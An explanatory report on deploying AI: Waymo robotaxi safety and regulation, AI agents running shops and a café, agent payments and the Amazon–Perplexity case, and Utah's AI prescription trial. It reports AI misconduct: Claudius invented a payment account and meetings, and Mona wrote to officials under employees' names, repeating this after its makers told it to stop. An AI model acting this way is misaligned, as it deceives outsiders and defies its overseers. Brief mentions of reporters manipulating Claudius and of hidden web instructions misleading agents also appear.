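From August 2025, Waymo had a permit to test eight cars with safety drivers in New York City. The city's transport department recorded no collisions. The permit expired on 31 March 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had once joined taxi drivers in a hunger strike, declined to renew it. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents about 28,000 drivers, sees robotaxis as a threat to its members' livelihoods. Many members remember how competition from Uber and Lyft cut the price of a taxi licence from more than $1 million to less than $200,000.

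Waymo has spent at least $1.8 million on lobbying New York state officials since 2019. Its head of public policy, Justin Kintz, said in response to the setbacks that some governments would take longer than others and that the company was committed to earning trust.

The Next Web mentions an argument in New York Magazine that independent proof of safety could change the city's mind. Such proof would help Waymo's case, but drivers who fear losing work have no reason to welcome a safer robotaxi and may have more to fear from it. New York's refusal limits Waymo's business there for as long as it lasts. It may slightly speed up Waymo's expansion elsewhere, because the cars can go to cities that want them.

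### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Researchers compare crashes per mile to find out whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The counts are not directly comparable, because robotaxi companies have had to report even light bumps to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Some roads are also more dangerous than others.

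Waymo publishes a comparison that tries to correct for this. It uses police-reported crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure to allow for unreported ones. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A Waymo car usually collides with somebody else's car, so it is fairer to compare Waymo's crash rate with the human rate per vehicle.

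By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
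| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

These are a company's figures about its own product, though anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.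 They concluded that people would have reported only about a fifth of the real crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

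Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features.

Part of Waymo's advantage in injuries arises because nobody was in its car in almost half of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. This cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. The comparison also uses the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars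 crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Researchers cannot say as much about Waymo's competitors, because most of them do not publish the miles they drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the share of each crash type within each group, but this method cannot show how often anyone crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading reports one by one will soon become impractical too, because the number of incidents is growing with the fleets. They want NHTSA to require standard monthly mileage reports. This simple rule change would do more than better software to help researchers verify safety.

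### Why deaths need far more miles

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles are not enough to compare them reliably. In 2013, Americans had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. If a robotaxi had the same death rate r, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

e^(−r·n)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when r·n is about 3, so a company needs to drive 275 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

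In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone before launching a service. By their method, showing that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would need more than 20 years at that pace, or about five years with 20,000 cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that strong evidence from other sources can reduce the distance. In one example, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. But if deaths occur, the same method can require 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

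These calculations may be too pessimistic for Waymo, whose advantage in other crashes is much larger than 20 per cent. City streets also have more fatal crashes than the national average. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. With such a small number, one or two deaths could change the result, and Waymo does not yet claim a difference.

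Someone also has to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include such a death even if no driver in the Waymo's place could have prevented it.

### The school-bus recall

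A car with a low crash rate can still break traffic laws. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign weren't visible. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

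Waymo changed its software by 17 November and formally recalled about 3,000 cars in December. The recall was a software update, so the cars did not have to visit a garage. But the violations continued, and by late January Austin's school district had recorded 23 of them, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was investigating whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That could mean later updates solved the problem, but that the fix took much longer than the company first said.

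NHTSA is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica in January, when a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact, and estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. Investigators are asking whether the car should have been driving more slowly outside a school.

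None of the bus violations caused a crash, so they do not appear in the comparisons with human drivers. Waymo could be much safer than people on average and still have a dangerous fault in one situation. Somebody has to watch for that situation to find the fault, as Austin's school district did with cameras on its buses.

### Who counts as the driver

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus*. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice is not a fine, but the company has to pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a permit, and that would cost Waymo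 far more than any traffic ticket.

Texas had already made the owner of an automated driving system its operator under traffic law. Waymo had therefore received 20 citations in Austin by the beginning of December 2025, although it was free to keep driving. California, by contrast, had strict permit rules but no way to ticket a driverless car.

The United Kingdom has the most complete law on who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company seeking government approval for a self-driving car must become its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must show that it is reputable and can afford its obligations, and it is then responsible for the car's driving. The government can fine it or withdraw the approval. A person sitting at the wheel cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If nobody needs to be at the wheel, as in a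 robotaxi, a licensed operator takes over the remaining duties, such as dealing with breakdowns.

The Act requires such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter test than Waymo's comparison, which also includes careless and drunk drivers.

The main part of the Act is due to come into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no authorised self-driving entities yet. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 under separate permits. Waymo was still testing in London in October. The law on liability has not stopped it from preparing a service, but it cannot launch a full commercial one until the rules are in place.

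### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when the software cannot interpret a situation, the car stops and sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers. Waymo says these workers provide information and do not take over the driving. After the collision in Santa Monica, a worker in Michigan called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb.

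Remote workers are meant to catch the software's mistakes, but they can also introduce new ones. In Austin on 12 January, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers on the spot did no better.

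Remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so the work grows with the distance driven, including miles without passengers. There were about 73 such stops an hour. If each took two minutes, two or three people could have handled them on average, with more needed at busy times. Remote help therefore does little to limit the number of rides at present.

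In 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that allow one remote safety operator to look after at most three driverless taxis. This rule could make remote staffing a limit, because each operator could replace at most three drivers however good the software became. If the same rule applied to Waymo, the company would need more than 1,300 operators on duty to run all 4,000 of its cars at once.

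Chinese companies can buy cheap electric cars at home without a tariff, and the city governments that decide where the cars may drive want the industry. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained about lost income in 2024, much as New York's drivers did, but the city let the service grow. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had reached that level six months earlier, with more expensive cars and permits that differed from state to state.

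## AI agents that run shops and use accounts

A robotaxi company mostly needs permission from a government, while a shopkeeper needs smaller permissions from many people. A landlord has to sign a lease, a bank has to open an account, suppliers have to accept orders, and a food inspector may want to see the kitchen. Since 2025, the start-up Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of small shops, at first with Anthropic, to find out how much of this work the agents can do.

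### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, in spring 2025. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius started with a sum of money and instructions to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

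Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius, and the email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment, so Claudius never had to persuade a real supplier to do business with it.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount although almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

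Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a fictitious meeting with that team, in which it supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke.

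Anthropic does not know what caused this. In an ordinary shop, the invented payment account would do more harm than the mistake about the blazer, because customers who followed the payment instructions could lose their money.

### Checklists and an AI chief executive

A December 2025 follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It got a customer database, a web browser, and a stock list showing what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

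One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. This made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic did not give Claudius the means to pay for anything, so that it always had to ask a person before buying. Claudius therefore achieved the better results with a human check on every purchase.

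A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was added, but it tripled the number of refunds. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money in spite of the second agent. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, a weakness that Catalini, Hui and Wu expect when one AI system checks another.

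Neither agent was reliable on legal matters. They were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick Claudius and eventually got bored. The company then let Wall Street Journal reporters try with a machine in their newsroom. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

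### A shop and a café with real leases

Andon Labs later opened businesses to the public. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card. According to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, the founders had funded the bank account that held the money. Luna found painters, chose the stock, interviewed applicants and set the opening hours. Fortune (2026) explains that the two people it hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

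Luna estimates that the shop has to take in about $500 a day to break even, and rent uses up half of that. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 by spring. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers. In August, Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

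The most recent of these businesses is a café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and gave it to Mona, which drew up a list of tasks, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. Mona also arranged electricity, internet and permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. But a company still had to take responsibility for these arrangements, and The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator.

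| | Office shop | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Money | People approved every purchase in phase two | $100,000 and a card from Andon Labs | Budget of about $21,000 |
| Physical work | Staff of Andon Labs and Anthropic | Two employees of Andon Labs | Two baristas, also employees of Andon Labs |
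| Latest known result | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 | No customers during a visit in September 2026 | Fewer than ten purchases on most days in November 2026 |

The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Mona had found some unusual income. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

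Mona struggled with anything physical. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the baristas thought they would explode. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders elsewhere. People served the coffee, as *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes, and they also caught some of these mistakes.

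By November the café's novelty had worn off. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. The café had fewer than ten purchases a day, so even an inexpensive model could cost that much. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona, by then running on a newer OpenAI model, had detected in summer that pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and people who came in for lunch walked out.

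Andon Labs had provided the lease and the bank account, so neither held these businesses back. They lacked customers, which was partly the agent's own fault. A better model might well keep pastries in stock, but it is harder to say whether any manager, human or AI, could make money from a gift shop with that rent. Andon Labs says it runs the businesses to find out how agents fail, so their losses are poor evidence of what a company seeking profit could achieve with the same models.

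### What a login proves

Most AI agents will not have a company to sign leases for them. People who want an agent to pay a bill or order groceries will usually want it to use their existing accounts.

A bank needs to know who is logging in and whether they are allowed to do what they ask. It treats whoever enters the password as the customer, since nobody else should have it. This reasoning fails when an agent uses the customer's password, because the bank can no longer tell whether the customer wanted a transfer, the agent misunderstood a request, or a web page with hidden instructions misled the agent. A thief's software would look much the same to the bank. Sharing the password also means that a customer who only wants the agent to pay the electricity bill cannot stop it from emptying the account.

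Many services can depend on one such check. Swedes use BankID, an electronic identity developed by a group of banks, for online banking, shopping and dealing with government agencies, according to Monperrus. To get one, people need a Swedish personal identity number and a bank account, according to the University of Gothenburg's advice for newcomers (2026). To open the account, they need a passport, perhaps proof of employment, and often have to visit the bank in person. An AI agent has no passport and cannot visit a branch, so it could use BankID only by borrowing a person's.

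Mona got its outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID. The police sent back its first application, which included a sketch of the street, though Mona had never seen it. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to answer a person faster. After its makers told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

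The software developer Willison (2026) objects that officials and suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment, and thinks a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. Such approval would have prevented both the sketch and the impersonation. If many agents filed applications like Mona's, the police would have good reason to require BankID on that website too, which would close the gap Mona used.

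Newer technical standards let an agent identify itself instead of posing as its user. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that these standards can show that an agent exists and that some system gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorize it. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. They are promoting their own design, but the gap they describe is real, because a bank that knows which program made a wrong payment still needs to know who is responsible for it.

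Even websites that allow AI agents can be hard for them to use. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, point out that websites shuffle search results, personalise rankings and deliberately obstruct bots. They consider a purchase with six steps, from finding a supplier to checking the delivery. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, all six work only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶).

This assumes that the agent never retries a failed step. If it could retry each one once, with the same chance of success, each step would work 99 per cent of the time and the whole purchase 94 per cent. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a payment may mean paying twice. Mona once placed ten orders with the same supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. Retrying does not help if a site blocks the agent on purpose.

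### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important legal dispute over such blocking concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon demanded in November 2025 that Perplexity keep the agent out of its shop, then sued. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports a further claim by Amazon that Perplexity agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, then resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

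In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To win under that law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without permission, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

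On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. The court decided that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because Comet shops on Amazon only when a user tells it to. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether an agent may use a website on somebody's behalf. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that the ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

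Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its decision and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the agent may shop on Amazon for now. The decision covers only the temporary ban, and Amazon can still try to win the lawsuit.

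In Amazon's case over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court considered the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and decided only that Amazon would probably lose under them. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers keep such agents out. The court did not order Amazon to make its site work for agents. A retailer can still try to detect and block them by technical means, or argue that customers who use them break its terms. The court's reasoning also depends on a user giving the instructions, so it would be harder to apply to an agent that decides for itself what to buy and where.

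### Paying through an agent

Other companies are building ways for agents to pay without a customer's password or card number. In October 2026 Shopify, whose software runs online shops, opened its catalogue of more than a billion products to agents. UA.News' *Shopify to open over 1 billion product listings to AI agents* and techAU's *Shopify Digital Stores are now ready for customers’ agents to go shopping* describe how a purchase works:

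1. The shopper connects an agent to an account with Shop, Shopify's shopping app, and sets rules such as a spending limit.
2. The agent searches the catalogue and can take the shopper's sizes, preferences and earlier orders into account.
3. The shopper approves the purchase. The agent cannot skip this step.
4. Shop Pay, the company's payment service, charges the card without showing it to the agent. If the seller does not use Shopify, Shop Pay sends a token from Mastercard, Visa or Discover instead.
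5. The order appears in the shopper's app.

A token is a number that stands in for a payment card. Only the card network can match it to the real card, and the network can limit where the token works, so somebody who steals it gains little. The seller only needs the payment network to accept the token, as with any other card payment, so it does not have to judge whether the agent is honest.

If the shopper later complains, Shopify can look up what they approved, but that record belongs to a company with an interest in the sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, is meant to leave evidence that anybody can check. The shopper's device signs a mandate, a statement listing the goods and the price, with a secret key that never leaves the device. The seller uses a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the mandate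 since.

Suppose a shopper wants two lamps and receives twenty. If the signed mandate lists two, the mistake happened after the shopper's approval, and the seller or the payment company has to correct it. If it lists twenty, the shopper approved twenty, perhaps without reading carefully. The evidence is weaker when the shopper isn't there to approve the final basket and has instead signed conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for less than $100 each. The mandate then proves that the agent stayed within the limits, but not that the shopper would have wanted those seats. Contract law determines whether the purchase still binds the shopper.

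It is too early to tell how many people will shop through AI agents. Shopify reports that more than 400 million people use Shop Pay, but this counts everyone who has paid with it, most of them without an agent. The number of products in the catalogue doesn't help either, since it only shows what agents could buy.

Approving every purchase is easy for someone who buys a few things a week, but a company whose agents place thousands of orders a day could not check each one carefully. It would have to rely on limits set in advance, which would bring back the problem of unverified work.

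### Customers or incumbents

Amazon says it keeps Perplexity out to protect customers, and the shop experiments partly support that reason. An agent that invents a payment account or writes to officials under a colleague's name should not have unrestricted use of somebody's bank login. If Comet did pose as an ordinary browser, Amazon also could not watch for mistakes that only agents make.

Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they do not look at advertisements, which Amazon sells in large numbers. Amazon is also developing its own AI shopping tools, so it evidently does not think all shopping by AI is too dangerous. Its security argument could still be sound, even if keeping agents out also protects its profits.

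One way to tell these explanations apart would be to see how Amazon treats an agent that identifies itself, proves what its user has approved and never handles the password. If Amazon still refused, security would be a poor explanation. Shopify's scheme shows that a large company can let in outside agents on roughly these terms. But Shopify has different interests, because it earns money when shops that use its software sell more, and every one of these purchases goes through its own payment service. Amazon would give up more by opening its shop to agents that also compare prices elsewhere.

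Access restrictions seem to be a temporary obstacle for agents that act for an identified person or company. Within a year of Amazon's lawsuit, a court had lifted the ban and Shopify had built a way for agents to connect, and neither change depended on more intelligent models. Banks will probably move more slowly than shops, because a mistaken transfer is harder to reverse than a mistaken purchase. In the meantime, agents can often work through existing accounts. For example, Shopify now lets merchants manage their stock and orders through nine outside agents, including ChatGPT and Claude. Shopify's own assistant makes changes only after the merchant has approved them.

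Tokens and mandates help a person pass on existing authority, so they are useless to an agent that acts for nobody. Luna and Mona could hire, buy and apply for permits because Andon Labs had signed the leases and agreed to employ the staff. A more capable agent without a company behind it still could not open an account at a Swedish bank unless it deceived somebody or the law changed.

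## Prescriptions, insurance and who answers for an AI's act

Andon Labs could sign a lease on behalf of its AI shopkeepers, but it could not have signed a prescription for a patient on their behalf, because US laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Those professionals can lose their licences or face malpractice suits if they prescribe carelessly. In Utah, a start-up called Doctronic has been testing an AI system that renews prescriptions under a temporary exemption from some of these laws.

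### The trial in Utah

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an AI policy office that can suspend a state rule for one company if the agency enforcing the rule agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all sides signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to authorise prescription renewals for 12 months. The state's licensing division promised not to treat this as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline doctors merely for letting their names be used on renewals that the AI had handled.

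Patients first prove who they are and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass difficult cases to a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

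*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs in the trial, including blood-pressure pills, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs as a precaution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions two later removals: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

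The original agreement reduced the doctors' part in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first stage longer. Each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can move to the second stage, and the AI office must approve the move.

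Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of them.

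These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. Nobody took a second look at renewals that the first doctor had approved, so the second opinion could only raise the score. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report after about three months, mentions neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefits. The first stage is also too short to detect rare mistakes. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such errors happen in less than about 1.2 per cent of cases (3 ÷ 250).

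Based on these results, the AI could reduce the number of cases doctors review by about two thirds. Out of 1,000 requests, it would refer 280 to a doctor. In the third stage, doctors would also check 5 to 10 per cent of the other 720, or 36 to 72 renewals, for a total of 316 to 352 cases. To save much more work, Doctronic would have to make the AI less cautious, and it plans to do so.

### The doctors' objections

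Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without such a check can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

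The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the AI had to make the same checks as a doctor. This is a good answer for the first stage, but it does less to justify the third, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had read them.

The American Medical Association also opposes prescribing without a doctor. Other physicians are more open to it. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told AP that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). He does not oppose this in principle, but he and other experts want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

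Utah cannot waive federal law, and nobody has settled whether Doctronic needs permission from the FDA. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think it is a medical device, which would put it under the FDA's authority. The FDA told Politico in January that the programme was outside its remit, but it could change its position.

In August 2026, the trial was still in its first stage, so doctors were approving every renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October. In late November, the AI office's website still listed Doctronic among its trials, with an October end date and no mention of an extension.

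Utah has gone further with other companies. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that examines a scan of the patient's face and issues a first prescription for one of eight acne creams or gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards. To reach the next stage, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a patient who should not get the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla met the licensing board before the trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state is also bringing in outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*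 (2026).

Utah is considering licences for AI systems. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists the idea of a "digital residency", in which the state would supervise an AI much as hospitals supervise new doctors. A licence would let the AI prescribe in its own name, but somebody else would still have to pay for any harm it did.

### Why an AI system cannot answer for itself

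A court can order damages only from a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law allows to own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI system is not a legal person, and it has no property that a victim could collect and no licence to lose. Switching it off would be a strange punishment, since another copy of the same model could keep running elsewhere.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers, just as it was for the rest of its website. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar German ruling from June 2026, which made Google liable for false statements in its AI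 search summaries. Google had argued that users know they should check such summaries themselves.

More than one company can be responsible for the same system. Blycha and colleagues cite a US case in which a court allowed a claim that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its models and AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI tested very capable models without adequate safeguards, so the case could help clarify what a developer owes people who never used its product.

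In Utah, a licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription the AI issues. Patients keep their right to sue, and the companies may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. The state says in its FAQ that licensing standards for the doctors involved are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the division's promise not to discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on Doctronic's renewals. A harmed patient could therefore sue that doctor, but the state has given up one of its own ways to hold the doctor accountable.

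### A company without people

Some US states have passed laws that deny legal personality to AI. Idaho's law, passed in 2022, also covers animals and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024, the same year it set up its AI office. These laws stop courts from recognising an AI system as a person, but they do not obviously stop the system from controlling a company, which is already a legal person.

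The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do this in 2014. Someone founds a limited liability company and writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then leaves, and the company has no human members. On Bayern's reading of US company law, it could still own property, sign contracts and go to court.

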